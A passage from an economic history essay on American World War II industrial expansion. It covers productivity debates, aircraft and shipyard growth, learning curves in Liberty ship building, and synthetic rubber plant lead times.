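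Field disagrees. His measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. He compares 1941, before full mobilisation, with 1948, when industry had returned to civilian work and unemployment was low. In those seven years manufacturing output grew 1.98 per cent a year, hours worked 1.94 per cent and private capital 3.90 per cent. Field gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3:

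productivity growth = 1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94 + 0.3 × 3.90) = −0.55 per cent a year

Manufacturing productivity therefore fell slightly between 1941 and 1948, after growing 3.25 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. It recovered after 1948, but grew only 1.49 per cent a year from 1949 to 1973. Railways, shops and utilities did better than manufacturing between 1941 and 1948, although they received little new capital during the war.

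Much of the disagreement with Gordon is about dates. Gordon measures from 1940 to 1950, and in 1940 many workers and machines were idle. Bringing them back into use raised measured productivity without any new knowledge. Between 1941 and 1948 total output grew 4.3 per cent a year, while labour and capital together grew 1.67 per cent, so productivity growth could not have exceeded 2.63 per cent a year, well short of Gordon's figure. The blog Nintil, summarising a later version of Field's paper, gives Field's estimate as 2.01 per cent. The blogger is 80 per cent confident that Field is broadly right, partly because no criticisms of the paper had been published, but that is weak evidence because the paper was recent.

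Field accepts that wartime workers learned a lot about making particular weapons. He argues that most of this knowledge lost its value when production stopped, because no country would again need thousands of identical cargo ships within a few years. His figures cannot show what would have happened without the war, so someone who agrees with Gordon could argue that manufacturing productivity would have fallen further. They would need to explain why it was about to fall after two decades of rapid growth.

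Many of the plants also lost value in peacetime. Mass production relied on tools that each did a single job, and companies scrapped most of these when they returned to civilian work. The government had scattered factories around the country for fear of bombing, and some buildings were only meant to last a few years. Often just one company bid for a plant, and prices were low. Field thinks the prices were generally reasonable, although some critics called them gifts to large contractors. Some plants stayed useful after the war, notably the new aluminium plants, which gave Alcoa a competitor.

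During the war, Time reported a survey in which business executives expected the government to recover 27 cents on the dollar from its $16 billion of war plants. Applying that discount to the Commerce Department's figures for 1945 reduces the government-owned stock from $50.2 billion to about $13.6 billion. Total business capital would then have grown by little more than 1 per cent in five years. This valuation is harsh, because a bomber plant was real capacity for as long as the country wanted bombers. But it suggests that most of the new capital was useful mainly for the war and added much less to what American industry could make afterwards.

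## Aircraft and tanks from car makers and new factories

The American military spent more on aircraft than on any other item. At its peak, this spending equalled a tenth of pre-war gross domestic product, according to Ilzetzki. American manufacturing as a whole took five or six years to double its capital during the war, but aircraft plants doubled their floor space about every 13 months because the government invested so heavily in them. The aircraft industry shows how quickly capacity can grow in one favoured industry, and how long new factories take to become useful.

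### Growth in numbers and in weight

American firms made fewer than 4,000 civilian and military planes in total in 1938, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Skilled mechanics assembled each plane from the floor up, adjusting the parts as they went, and an order for fifty planes was considered large. By 1940 output had reached about 13,000 planes, a little under half of them military. The table shows military output from *The Production Record*, with doubling times calculated from each year's growth.

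| Year | Military aircraft | Doubling time | Airframe weight, with spares | Doubling time | Weight per plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 8 months | 24.6 million lb | – | 4,100 lb |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 7 months | 90.5 million lb | 6 months | 4,700 lb |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 9 months | 314.8 million lb | 7 months | 6,600 lb |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 14 months | 758.8 million lb | 9 months | 8,800 lb |
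| 1944 | 96,318 | 6 years | 1,101.1 million lb | 22 months | 11,400 lb |

The total weight of planes grew faster than their number because the average plane became nearly three times as heavy. At first the armed forces needed planes to train pilots. Trainers made up 48 per cent of deliveries in 1941 but only 8 per cent in 1944, according to the official counts in *Aircraft and Equipment*. Over the same period, four-engined bombers rose from under 2 per cent of deliveries to 17 per cent. By 1944 these bombers made up about 40 per cent of all airframe weight.

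The weight figures also include spare parts, which a count of planes leaves out. Before Pearl Harbor the White House wanted as many complete planes as possible, and manufacturers sometimes neglected spares to deliver planes on time. By the summer of 1941 the Army's air arm was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. Deliveries that year therefore overstate how many planes were available to fly.

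*Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson, 1944) reports that monthly aircraft output by weight rose 30-fold between January 1941 and May 1944, doubling about every eight months. The number of planes delivered each month grew more linearly, rising by about 3,000 during 1942 and 3,300 during 1943. Output peaked in March 1944 by number and in May by weight. The armed forces were reducing their requirements by then, so the factories could probably have made more.

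### How much came from new plant

According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, floor space at airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 13.1 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 25.5 million a year later, 117 million in January 1943 and 175 million that December, a 13-fold increase in four years. A year's output depends on the space available throughout the year, and average space rose about ninefold between 1940 and 1944. Output by weight rose 45-fold over the same period, so each square foot produced about five times as much.

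Floor space therefore doubled just over three times while output doubled five and a half times. On this measure, new plant accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the doublings in output. *The Production Record* estimates that floor space grew twelvefold when subcontractors' space is included, which would raise the share to about two-thirds.

Aircraft production relied on new plants far more than munitions production as a whole, because the industry had few factories at the start. Between 1940 and 1945 the United States invested $3.84 billion in aircraft plants, and the government provided 89 per cent of it. Of the money that the Army Air Forces oversaw, about 61 per cent went to machinery and equipment and 35 per cent to buildings. Ilzetzki finds that the share for buildings was 60 per cent in airframe plants, because they needed large assembly halls.

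The workforce grew faster than the floor space. Levenson estimates that the industry and its suppliers had at most 100,000 workers in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. Assembly lines let companies hire people without the skills of a pre-war aircraft mechanic, and by August 1944 women made up 40 per cent of the workforce in airframe plants. But so many workers left that in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to increase their workforce by 1,000.

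Airframe weight delivered per worker rose from 21 pounds a month in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Longer hours explain part of the increase in 1941, but from 1942 onwards workers were producing more per hour.

Plants also ran longer hours. In 1938 most ran little more than one shift. Ilzetzki measures capital utilisation as the hours employees worked as a share of the hours they would have worked if the plant had been fully staffed day and night. Utilisation was typically about 35 per cent before the war, equivalent to 60 hours a week at full staffing, and peaked at 52 per cent, or 87 hours, at the end of 1942.

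That increase would raise output per square foot by about half, far less than the fivefold rise. Larger planes explain some of the rest, since the number of planes per square foot rose only about 80 per cent. Moving assembly lines, subcontracting and practice also contributed. Utilisation fell during 1943 while output was still growing rapidly, so longer hours cannot explain that year's growth.

### How long new factories took

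When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had delivered a plane. The rapid growth in production in 1940 and 1941 came from existing factories and extensions to them. Britain and France paid for many of the extensions, committing about $123 million to American aircraft plants by February 1941. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits their orders with bringing forward the peak of American production by as much as a year.

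The same history gives average lead times for different kinds of project.

| Project | Time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable plane |
| Switching an operating plant to another type of plane | 28 months |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 months |

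Converting a car engine factory took about as long as building a new engine plant because both needed special machinery, which took as long to make as a factory building took to put up. Switching to another type of plane took 28 months, but this was less disruptive than it may seem because the plant usually kept making the old model while it prepared for the new one.

After building its first plane, a new assembly plant took another 13 months on average to reach full production. In December 1942 General Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, told his staff that four new bomber plants were operating at 20 per cent of capacity or less. The government had signed their construction contracts in February and March 1941. Installed capacity therefore rose well before output did.

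Managers, like materials and labour, were often scarce. Average employment at the five biggest airframe makers rose from 3,500 in late 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* quotes a study that called the time needed to build up management one of the main limits on the speed of expansion. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed poor management for late deliveries, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials, particularly aluminium.

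Some of the delay came before construction began. In June 1940 Congress limited profits on aircraft contracts to 8 per cent, and the manufacturers refused to sign them. They also wanted to write off new plants against tax over five years instead of sixteen or more, in case the emergency ended and left them with empty factories. Seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for only 33. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the faster write-off.

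New designs took longer still. Six combat planes whose design began between 1936 and 1938 took an average of about four and a quarter years to go from the start of design to the military's acceptance of the 500th aircraft. For five designs begun between 1939 and early 1941, wartime urgency shortened the average by only about 15 months, to about three years.

### Willow Run

In the winter of 1940–41, the government chose Ford to help make the B-24, a large four-engined bomber. Officials had planned two new bomber plants but found in December that these could not meet the production target, so they decided on four assembly plants, with car companies supplying parts. Ford would build a factory at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan, and make 100 sets of B-24 parts a month for aircraft companies to assemble in Texas and Oklahoma.

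In May 1941 President Roosevelt accepted a national target of 500 four-engined bombers a month. Officials enlarged the planned factory by about 200 per cent so it could make 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers a month.

Ford's Willow Run plant opened in 1942 but built most of its B-24s in 1944 and 1945. Ford built 6,791 complete B-24s during the war, according to Correll (2013), in *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal*. It built 5,476 of them in 1944 and 1945, according to *World War II*, a history of the aircraft industry's part in the war. Ford had therefore built only about 1,300, or one in five, by the end of 1943, three years after it joined the programme. In 1944 Willow Run produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than any other American plant and about 8 per cent of the national total.

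Correll reports that Willow Run at one point turned out 500 bombers a month, well above its usual rate. The plant built 5,476 bombers in 1944 and 1945, which is about 270 a month if production lasted until the end of the war, and more if it ended earlier. The figure of 500 may include sets of parts as well as complete bombers.

Ford caused some of the delay itself. It set up a complete assembly line from the start, had great difficulty adapting car-making methods to airframes, and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had first sought. A car maker could keep a model unchanged for at least a year, which made it worthwhile to build tools that made only one part. But the Army ordered 575 design changes to the bomber in Willow Run's first year, Correll writes, and stopping the line for each one would have left few finished planes.

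The armed forces could not freeze the design, because crews needed different equipment for different theatres and kept learning from combat. The Army let factories build a standard model and had the finished planes altered at separate modification centres. The first centre opened in January 1942, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people. Figures for factory labour per plane therefore leave out some of the work needed to make each plane ready for combat.

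Willow Run was slow, but less exceptional than its reputation suggests. With a start in early 1941 and the average time of 31 months, it would have reached full production in the second half of 1943. It took several months longer, but it was also an unusually large plant, and its planned size had roughly tripled after the original decision.

### What car makers could reuse

Car factories were better suited to making engines than airframes. Levenson describes aircraft engine plants as giant machine shops, much like those of the car industry. Airframe plants were assembly halls with high ceilings and wide bays. The Army concluded in October 1940 that car factories lacked the space and clearance to assemble aircraft without extensive alterations.

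Two months later Walter Reuther, a senior official of the car workers' union, proposed that the industry build 500 fighter planes a day without cutting car production. He argued that half of the industry's capacity was idle. Car companies replied that only 10 to 15 per cent of their machine tools were suitable for military work, while labour leaders and tool makers estimated 50 per cent. By June 1942 the industry had converted 66 per cent of its tools.

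Reuther was closer to the truth about the tools, but *The Army Air Forces in World War II* casts doubt on whether car makers could have carried out such a large programme while maintaining car production. The plan would also have produced far more fighters than the Allies needed, when the main shortage was of bombers. Officials dropped the plan in January 1941.

No car company wanted to convert its own factories while its competitors kept selling cars, so the government paid for new ones. Buick, Studebaker, Chevrolet and Ford built new plants for aircraft engines, while Packard used an empty factory in Detroit. The Dodge plant in Chicago had as much floor space as the whole American aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. These plants benefited from the car industry's managers, engineers and production methods, but much of their capital was new.

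Conversion began in earnest only after Pearl Harbor, when the government stopped passenger car production. This released materials as well as factories. In 1939 the car industry had used 18 per cent of the country's steel, half of its rubber and nearly 10 per cent of its aluminium. Saving materials had been the main reason for the first cuts to car production in 1941.

Car companies eventually produced more than half of American aircraft engine horsepower, but a far smaller share of finished airframes. Between 1940 and 1944, Ford made 6.2 per cent of total airframe weight and General Motors' Eastern Aircraft division made 2.4 per cent, though car makers also supplied parts to aircraft companies.

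Of the two main engine designers, Wright expanded mostly by building branch plants it controlled, while Pratt & Whitney licensed its designs widely to car companies. Wright produced more horsepower until the end of 1941, but Pratt & Whitney and its licensees produced far more over the rest of the war. From July 1940 to August 1945 they made about 339,000 engines, compared with 219,000 of Wright's designs. (The first figure excludes 55,000 engines that Packard made to a Rolls-Royce design, which the official table credits to Pratt & Whitney.) Other differences between the firms could explain part of the gap, but licensing gave Pratt & Whitney access to experienced managers when they were scarce.

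### Tanks

Car and locomotive firms had made almost no tanks before the war. Wanek (2026) explains in *Arsenal in Transition* that tanks were still a new technology, and that American companies had to develop them quickly while mass-producing them for the first time. The firms therefore had less experience to draw on than aircraft companies did.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), in *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*, estimated how much experience American industry already had with each product. For weapons, they relied mainly on output in the First World War. Their estimates are 0.01 for tanks, 0.21 for aircraft and 1.99 for trucks.

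According to Correll, car makers nevertheless supplied 80 per cent of America's tanks and tank parts. But growth rates for tanks are a poor guide to how fast industry can expand, because tank output started close to zero.

Supplying the Army with trucks, by contrast, required little conversion because car companies already made them in large numbers. Vehicles and their parts made up more than 70 per cent of the car industry's military output in 1940 and more than 56 per cent in 1941. Wanek finds that converted factories made most of the military trucks and jeeps, while aircraft, tanks and warships needed new government-funded plants as well as existing ones.

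### Britain's earlier start

Britain began expanding several years before the United States. From the mid-1930s it built shadow factories, which were additional aircraft and engine plants run largely by car firms. If these took as long as American assembly plants to reach full production, a factory begun in 1936 would have done so between the summers of 1938 and 1939, just before the war.

*The Production Record* gives British output for each year of the war.

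| Year | British aircraft | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 7,940 | – | – |
| 1940 | 15,049 | 90% | 13 months |
| 1941 | 20,094 | 34% | 29 months |
| 1942 | 23,672 | 18% | 4 years |
| 1943 | 26,263 | 11% | 7 years |
| 1944 | 26,461 | 1% | over 90 years |

In 1939 Britain made nearly four times as many military planes as the United States, and it was still slightly ahead in 1941. Britain's wartime output grew fastest in 1940, before America's new combat-plane factories had delivered anything. This timing is consistent with Britain benefiting from plants it had begun years earlier. However, the totals include planes from the established aircraft companies, so we can't tell from them how much the shadow factories contributed.

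The number of planes also understates Britain's later growth, because factories built more heavy bombers. The average British plane weighed about 4,300 pounds in 1941 and 8,000 in 1944. The total weight of planes built rose about 2.4-fold in those three years, doubling every 28 months, while the number of planes rose by only a third.

### Whether demand made factories more productive

Wartime aircraft plants became much more productive as they received more orders, but the orders may not have caused the improvement, because the government had good reason to send them to plants that were already improving. Ilzetzki finds that production lines with more cumulative output had usually been more productive for months beforehand. Earlier studies of learning curves, which track the fall in labour or cost per unit as cumulative output rises, often did not correct for this.

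Ilzetzki's study uses monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. They cover 204 production lines across 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Each plant reported how many hours of labour, including subcontractors' work, had gone into the last plane it delivered that month. Plants also reported their shifts and floor space, which Ilzetzki uses to adjust his productivity estimates for how much capital they had and how intensively they used it.

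To separate the effect of orders from the reasons for placing them, Ilzetzki looks at demand for broad types of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters and transports. For a line making B-24s, he measures demand by the number of bombers that all other lines produced in the same month. He argues that military strategy determined how many bombers the country wanted, regardless of how efficient any one B-24 plant was. For example, heavy losses in a raid on Schweinfurt in August 1943 convinced commanders that bombers needed fighter escorts.

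When demand for the aircraft made on a production line rose by 1 per cent, the line's productivity rose by about a third of a per cent within a year. If the same relationship held for large changes, a line whose orders doubled would become about 26 per cent more productive. It would still need about 59 per cent more labour and capital to fill those orders, compared with 100 per cent more if its productivity had not changed.

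Productivity grew 60 to 100 per cent more in plants that started the war with high utilisation than in those with low utilisation. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare hours can meet extra orders by adding a shift, but each additional hour costs more when a plant already runs long hours, so a busy plant has more to gain from reorganising the work. He finds that the busiest plants subcontracted more work in response to demand. He also finds some evidence that they were quicker to adopt assembly lines. Absenteeism rose less in plants where employees already worked long hours.

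This helps explain why output kept rising after the slack of 1940 had gone, but the evidence has limits. A new method that spread through every bomber plant at once would raise both productivity at a given plant and output at the others, even if demand didn't change. Ilzetzki cites wartime reports that military needs drove production schedules, which makes shared new methods less likely to explain the whole result. Busy plants may also have differed in other ways, such as having better managers. Because the study compares production lines with one another, it cannot measure how much demand raised productivity across the whole industry.

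## American merchant ships and the part played by learning

Merchant ships are capital goods, unlike aircraft and tanks, because they carry materials and products for the rest of the economy. The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946) gives yearly deliveries from the yards that worked for the Commission, the federal agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding. It measures them in deadweight tons, the weight of cargo, fuel, water and stores that a ship can carry.

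| Year | Ships | Liberty ships among them | Deadweight tons | Multiple of previous year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 28 | 0 | 0.34 million | – | – |
| 1940 | 54 | 0 | 0.64 million | 1.9 | 13 months |
| 1941 | 103 | 2 | 1.16 million | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 1942 | 760 | 542 | 8.09 million | 7.0 | 4 months |
| 1943 | 1,949 | 1,232 | 19.27 million | 2.4 | 10 months |
| 1944 | 1,786 | 727 | 16.30 million | 0.85 | – |

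Tonnage rose 56-fold between 1939 and 1943, doubling about every eight months. Early in 1942 President Roosevelt asked for 8 million tons that year and 16 million the next, and the yards exceeded both targets. Tonnage fell in 1944 partly because it measures how much ships can carry, and yards were switching to military vessels, which carry little cargo for their size. Measured by the weight of the ships themselves, output was higher in 1944 than in 1943.

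The American merchant fleet also grew quickly. ibiblio's *U.S. Merchant Marine at War* puts ocean-going merchant ships at 11.85 million tons in February 1942. The U.S. Maritime Commission expected more than 50 million tons by the end of the war, according to its *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1944* (1945). Growth from 11.85 to 50 million tons by August 1945 implies a doubling time of about 20 months, net of sinkings, whereas American manufacturing capital took five or six years to double. The fleet could grow faster because it was small compared with what the country could build, and deliveries in 1943 alone exceeded the whole fleet of February 1942. But cargo ships don't produce more cargo ships, so the fleet's growth depended on steel, engines and labour from a much larger economy that was growing far more slowly.

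### New yards

In 1937 the United States had 10 yards that could build ocean-going ships. It had 40 by the end of 1941, and two years later almost 80 yards of all kinds held Maritime Commission contracts. At its height the programme employed 702,000 people in these yards. Many needed housing, so the Commission spent $54 million on about 36,000 homes.

Marinship, a yard at Sausalito on San Francisco Bay, shows how fast a builder could start from an unprepared site. After 28 March 1942 the builders removed about 42 houses, dynamited a point of land and filled in mudflats for six slipways, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. (A slipway, or way, is the sloping berth where workers assemble a hull before launching it.) The Sausalito Historical Society's *The Place, the Ships, the People* says that residents had about 30 days to leave. Workers laid the first keel on 27 June and launched the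 ship on 26 September, six months after work on the site began.

According to WW2DB's *Marinship Shipbuilding*, the Marinship yard was almost ready before the government had finished designing the oil tankers it wanted built there, so the yard began with 15 cargo ships of a standard type. It went on to build 78 tankers.

New aircraft assembly plants took 18 months on average to produce an acceptable plane. Shipyards probably started sooner because much of the work took place in the open, with cranes and welding equipment instead of special machinery for each part. This comparison makes shipyards look slightly faster than they were, since a newly launched ship still needed fitting out. The first ship from California Shipbuilding in Los Angeles spent 126 days on the slipway and another 147 in the water before delivery in February 1942, according to Shipbuilding History's *California Shipbuilding*.

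This delay helps explain why output grew by such a large multiple in 1942. The country had 30 more yards at the end of 1941 than in 1937, but they had delivered only two Liberty ships. When the new yards began to deliver regularly, more than a year of investment showed up in the output figures almost at once.

### One design, built in sections

The Liberty ship was a slow cargo vessel that could carry 10,800 deadweight tons. The Commission chose it because better designs took too long to build. Faster ships also needed turbines, and too few American factories made them until the beginning of 1944.

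Because shipyards kept almost entirely to one design, suppliers could make the same parts in large numbers and workers could repeat the same tasks. Prefabrication made more use of this repetition. Workers assembled large sections of the hull elsewhere in the yard, rather than building it piece by piece on the slipway, and cranes lifted the sections into place. Several crews could then work on the same ship at once. Welding suited this method because it joined steel plates directly, while riveting required workers to line up holes in overlapping plates and hammer a rivet through each one.

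The first two Liberty ships took around 35 weeks to build. The average fell to 122 days by June 1942, 55 days by that December and 39 days in December 1943, its lowest point. Naval Gazing (2021), a blog on naval history, reports that the time on the slipway fell by 80 per cent between the first and tenth rounds of ships at a yard. The most famous case, the Robert E. Peary, was launched less than five days after its keel was laid, which the blog describes as a propaganda exercise.

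Slipways were usually the bottleneck, so yards could deliver more ships by building each one faster. If a yard keeps the same number of ships under construction, halving the time per ship doubles its deliveries. On that basis, the fall from 122 to 55 days would have raised output 2.2-fold in six months, a doubling time of about five months. The fall from 55 to 39 days would have raised output only 1.4-fold over the next year, a doubling time of about two years.

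However, a ship built faster did not necessarily take less labour. Prefabrication moved work away from the slipway, and a yard could also assign more workers to each ship. Economists have therefore studied labour hours per ship, which also fell greatly.

### The learning curve

The usual formula for a learning curve is:

unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.33, cost falls by about 20 per cent with every doubling. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported roughly this rate in aircraft manufacturing.

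Suppose the first ship at a yard takes a million hours of labour and b is 0.33. The second ship takes about 800,000 hours, the fourth 630,000 and the eighth 500,000. The 128th takes about 200,000. Building another 128 ships reduces this only to 160,000, because it doubles the total just once more.

The same formula gives a rough description of Liberty building times. The yards had delivered 544 Liberty ships by the end of 1942 and 1,776 by the end of 1943, while average building time fell from 55 to 39 days:

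b = ln(55 ÷ 39.2) ÷ ln(1,776 ÷ 544) = 0.29

Building time therefore fell by 18 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. At this rate, halving it again would have required about 20,000 ships in total, or another 15 years of building at the 1943 pace. Two dates are too few for a reliable estimate, and the calculation does not show that experience caused the improvement.

### Learning, capital and cracked hulls

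In a 1965 study of Liberty ships, the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning by workers and organisations. But Searle had found in 1945, according to Lafond and colleagues, that rates of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. If yards building the same design improved at such different rates, experience with that design could not be the whole explanation, and better management may have contributed.

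Added capital may also explain some of the rise in output per worker. Yards kept adding equipment after they opened. Calship, for example, grew from 8 slipways to 14. A study that compares output per worker only with cumulative output implicitly assumes that the yard's equipment did not matter or did not change.

Suppose a shipyard doubles both capital and output per worker. With a capital weight of 0.3, as in Field's productivity calculation, the extra capital alone raises output per worker by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23. That is 30 per cent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. A study that left out capital would attribute the whole improvement to experience, because experience was rising at the same time.

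The economist Peter Thompson tested these assumptions at Calship in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), using newly available archival records. He found that the increase in output per worker was strongly associated with more capital per worker and with falling quality. Lafond and colleagues summarise his revised 2001 study as showing that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from additional capital.

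Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures. A crack in a riveted hull tended to stop at the joint between two plates, but in a welded hull it could keep going. The welded tanker Schenectady cracked across its hull while in port. Designers later rounded the corners of the hatches, where cracks were likely to start, and shipbuilders added barriers to stop cracks from spreading. Because the productivity figures are based on tonnage and don't account for quality, a yard that worked faster and less carefully could appear more productive even though some of its ships were worse.

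Thompson's results are compatible with experience having mattered. Managers may have known which cranes and slipways to add because they had already built dozens of ships, in which case the gains from using capital better also reflect learning. Capital and experience also increased together at the same yard, so their effects are hard to separate. But the records show that the large fall in labour per ship did not come from practice alone.

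Shipyards seem to have retained what they learned during the programme, despite high worker turnover. Some earlier studies concluded that yards quickly lost this knowledge, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero.

### Experience and time across American war products

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried to separate the effect of experience from improvements that would have come with time anyway, such as better methods from other industries. This is difficult in peacetime. When output grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative output eventually does too, so experience and time rise together and a statistical test cannot separate their effects on costs. War production grew rapidly, levelled off and then fell, so experience no longer rose steadily with time.

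One example is Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as monthly output fell, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than how many cars Ford was making each month.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The most detailed has 152 monthly series on hours of labour per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, 23 for Ford products and 5 for ships. Another gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products. The third contains price indices for War Department contracts. They estimated the following relationship:

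percentage fall in cost = time trend + b × percentage growth in experience

| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall with each doubling of experience | Share credited to time | Share credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Cost per unit | 0.8% | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% | 46% |

The falls per doubling come from applying the learning-curve formula to Lafond and colleagues' estimates of b. In the version they published in 2022, they conclude that experience and outside progress were roughly equally important.

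Labour per unit fell about eight times as fast as the cost measures. Most of the labour series are for aircraft, which improved unusually quickly, but Lafond and colleagues also suggest that growing capital may have raised output per worker more than overall productivity. The cost figures are therefore a safer guide to how much more an economy can produce from all its resources.

The percentages credited to time and experience are uncertain. They depend on estimates of how much manufacturers had already learned before the war, although Lafond and colleagues find that time's share stays below about 70 per cent under plausible assumptions. When they allow each category of contract to have its own time trend, the effect of experience on prices disappears, though with a wide margin of error. They also had no product-level data on capital or research, so they could have credited experience or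 time with some of the effect that Thompson attributes to capital in the shipyards.

Contract prices rose, however, for the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing. American manufacturers had made these goods in large quantities before the war, so wartime orders added relatively little to their experience.

### How much learning adds to growth

Learning lets a yard produce more with the same workers and machines, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the amount of labour and capital stays fixed, output is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power b. Solving for growth over time gives:

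output ∝ time^(b ÷ (1 − b))

With b at 0.33, output rises roughly with the square root of time. A yard that doubled its output between the end of its third month and the end of its first year would need until the end of its fourth year to double it again.

Learning has a larger effect when labour and capital are also growing, because faster production builds up experience sooner. If these inputs grow at a steady rate, the formula leads to:

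growth rate of output = growth rate of inputs ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose labour and capital both double every five years. The two cost measures from Lafond and colleagues imply values of b of about 0.06 and 0.11, which would shorten the doubling time for output to about four and a half years. Adding their time trend of 0.4 per cent a month shortens it to about three and a half years. This is a substantial gain, but the shipbuilding figures for 1942 show doubling times of only a few months. Growth that fast required a rapid increase in yards and workers, which came mostly from outside the industry.

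These gains also depend on making the same product for a long time. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories had to change products suddenly. Shipbuilders had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they began replacing the Liberty ship with the faster Victory ship. The U.S. Maritime Commission spent $31 million on additional facilities in the year to June 1944, mostly to prepare yards for the change. Deliveries still fell by 17 per cent from the first half of that year to the second, largely because Victory ships and special military vessels took far more labour to build.

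## Synthetic rubber, light metals, steel and electricity in the United States

A car company could switch to making trucks or aircraft engines, but few existing factories could switch to making rubber, aluminium or electricity, so expanding these industries took purpose-built plants. Their wartime growth shows how long an economy must wait for new capacity when it has little to convert, and how slowly its largest industries grow even when a government will pay for almost any expansion.

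### The loss of natural rubber

The United States used 781,259 long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) of natural rubber in 1941, mostly for tyres, and grew almost none. Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled the plantations that had supplied 97 per cent of American rubber. Imports exceeded a million tons in 1941 but totalled only 583,053 tons over the next four years (Field 2025, *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*). The country's stockpile peaked at 634,152 tons in April 1942, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

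In September 1940 Edward Stettinius, who oversaw raw materials at the National Defense Advisory Commission, warned President Roosevelt that synthetic rubber plants would take 18 months to build. Plants begun at once would have opened in March 1942, just as the Asian rubber supply stopped. But Jesse Jones, who controlled the money, doubted that the country needed them. According to the timeline in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, he rejected a programme of 100,000 tons a year in November 1940, cancelled the effort in February 1941, and accepted a 40,000-ton programme that May. After Pearl Harbor the target rose to 400,000 tons in January 1942, 700,000 in March and 845,000 in September.

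### The technology and the choice of process

The programme relied on Buna S, a rubber that the German company IG Farben had developed. Manufacturers make it by linking butadiene, a gas, with about a third as much styrene. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, reports that German firms had made considerable progress in using it for tyres by 1938. Standard Oil of New Jersey had a research agreement with IG Farben and took over the American patent rights when the two companies separated in September 1939.

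American companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was no supply to divert. Standard had tried without much success to find a cheap way of making it from oil or natural gas. In 1941 work began on four small plants to combine the two ingredients. Time reported that the first would take about a year to build and could make 10,000 tons a year, a little over 1 per cent of the country's needs. Nobody had started building a butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

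Standard planned to make butadiene from petroleum. This was cheaper in the long run than making it from alcohol, but the plants were complicated, the process was largely untested, and it used refinery gases that were also needed for aviation fuel. Plants that used alcohol were simpler and needed less equipment. The first plans left alcohol out, partly because officials thought there was none to spare. Jones later admitted to a government inquiry, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it."

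In the spring of 1942 a Senate committee pressed for the use of farm products to make rubber, and officials found distilling capacity they had overlooked. In May they planned for 220,000 tons of the yearly rubber target to be made from alcohol. The War Production Board had already ordered whiskey distillers to turn 60 per cent of their capacity to industrial alcohol. Conversion therefore helped even in synthetic rubber, because old distilleries could supply alcohol to the new chemical plants.

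That September the Rubber Survey Committee, led by the financier Bernard Baruch, recommended adding another 140,000 tons of Buna S capacity and making no further changes of process. Solo points out that the committee had no time to compare the processes properly. It judged that those already chosen would eventually work, and that changing them so late would cause more delay.

### Lead time and growth

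The plant at Institute, West Virginia, which made butadiene from alcohol, was among the quickest. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, construction of the first butadiene unit began in April 1942, and it was running in January 1943. The units that turned butadiene and styrene into rubber took seven months to build, and the plant shipped its first rubber on 31 March 1943. That was about a year after construction began and nearly 15 months after the government raised its target to 400,000 tons.

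The table lists when the larger butadiene plants opened, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. The last column compares each plant's total output up to June 1944 with what it would have made at rated capacity from the month it opened.

| Opened | Raw material | Rated capacity, tons a year | Output as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1943 | Alcohol | 80,000 | 133% |
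| April 1943 | Petroleum | 30,000 | 59% |
| May 1943 | Petroleum | 15,000 | 118% |
| July 1943 | Alcohol | 80,000 | 119% |
| August 1943 | Alcohol | 60,000 | 136% |
| February 1944 | Petroleum | 100,000 | 44% |
| April 1944 | Petroleum | 50,000 | 29% |
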